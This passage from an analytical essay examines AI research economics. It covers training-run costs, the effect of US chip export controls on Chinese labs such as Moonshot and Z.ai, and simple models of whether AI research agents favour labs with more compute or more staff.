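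The $1.1 million excludes staff, data, failures and anything DeepSeek didn't publish, and MiniMax's and Z.ai's accounts suggest that these omitted costs are large. If final runs also made up 12% to 23% of DeepSeek's R&D compute, an $8.2 million run would imply a total of $36 million to $68 million for that compute. This range is only illustrative, but even its upper end is below the $91 million price of one run at Llama's size.

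### When money can't buy chips

A well-funded lab can normally rent the chips it needs, but Chinese labs often can't because the United States restricts exports of the best ones. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

Renting chips in other countries was one way around this until 19 November 2026, when a US rule began requiring licences for large amounts of such computing power. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that the company has already given up a $150 million contract for Nvidia's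 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. At late-November prices, that would rent about 1,800 B200s, one type of Blackwell chip, for a year.

Moonshot may have some access to banned chips in China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the company agreed to rent 32 servers containing them. Moonshot disputes the documents.

Barnett argues that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress much, because rival countries already have enough hardware for the experiments. Moonshot's forecast is consistent with this, since it is about releasing major models. A lab can discover a better attention design with a few hundred thousand dollars of computing and still lack the chips to train a frontier model with it.

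Scarcity may also change what researchers look for. Z.ai is behind schedule on GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters. One source blamed the delay partly on American safeguards against distillation, and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, which is based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If tests outside the company confirm this, Z.ai will have found an improvement that a lab with plenty of chips has less reason to look for.

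### Do agents help whoever lacks staff or whoever has chips?

Agents make research labour cheap. In the TasteVal tests, a run with Claude Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. Whether this helps a lab with few researchers depends on Whitfill and Wu's σ.

Suppose an incumbent has ten times the research compute of a small lab and three times the staff. Agents then make everyone's labour ten times as productive. With equal weights on compute and labour, their formula gives:

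| How well labour replaces compute | Incumbent's research effort compared with the small lab's, before agents | After agents |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 4.6 times | 8.3 times |
| Well (σ = 2.58) | 6.1 times | 4.1 times |

If labour is a poor substitute for chips, both labs soon have more ideas than they can test, and the one with more chips pulls ahead. A shortage of chips matters less if labour is a good substitute, because abundant labour can partly make up for it.

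Agents also run on chips themselves. Tadepalli models this by treating research as many tasks that all have to get done. Let L be the number of human researchers, X the number of researchers that the agents running on a lab's compute are equivalent to, and α the share of tasks that agents can do. If tasks are fairly hard to substitute for one another (an elasticity of 0.5, close to Tadepalli's 0.61), the lab's research capacity is

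1/[α²/X + (1−α)²/L],

until α reaches X/(L + X). After that, capacity stays at L + X. With ten human researchers, this gives:

| Share of tasks agents can do | Capacity when compute equals 90 researchers | Capacity when agents are twice as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36 | 38 |
| 80% | 90 | 132 |
| 90% | 100 | 182 |
| 99% | 100 | 190 |

When agents can do 50% of the tasks, the ten people doing the rest limit the pace of research, so more efficient agents barely help. Going from 90% to 99% doesn't raise capacity at all, because the same chips are spread over more work. Research then speeds up only if the agents get more done per chip or the lab gets more chips.

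Tadepalli uses the model to test whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no more chips or people. It did in 49% of simulations, which Tadepalli warns is not a probability. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of them. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so a real lab faces a harder choice than the table suggests, because chips running agents can't test the agents' ideas at the same time.

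A small lab can rent agents instead of running them on its own chips, but it pays the market price. At list prices, the AI used by OpenAI's median researcher in October would cost about $600,000 over 250 working days if they kept up that rate. A lab with 50 researchers would pay $30 million a year for the same usage per person, nearly as much as MiniMax spent on its final training runs. OpenAI pays only the cost of the computing, though it could otherwise use those chips to serve customers.

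Incumbents can also use their best models before anyone else, and decide who else gets access. Ho points out that a frontier lab could run more copies of its best models on its own research than rivals can afford. In April, he judged the resulting speed-up noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. METR's October study of Anthropic suggests it may be changing already. A small lab's most useful research tool may come from a company whose terms restrict using it to build a competitor.

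Open-weight models give small labs an alternative, because nobody can withdraw a model that a lab has already downloaded. In Prime Intellect's August test, the open model Kimi K3 did about as well as Claude Opus 5, though Claude Fable 5, which ran for longer, did much better. A lab that relied on Kimi K3 would have had a useful research agent, though weaker than the leading ones.
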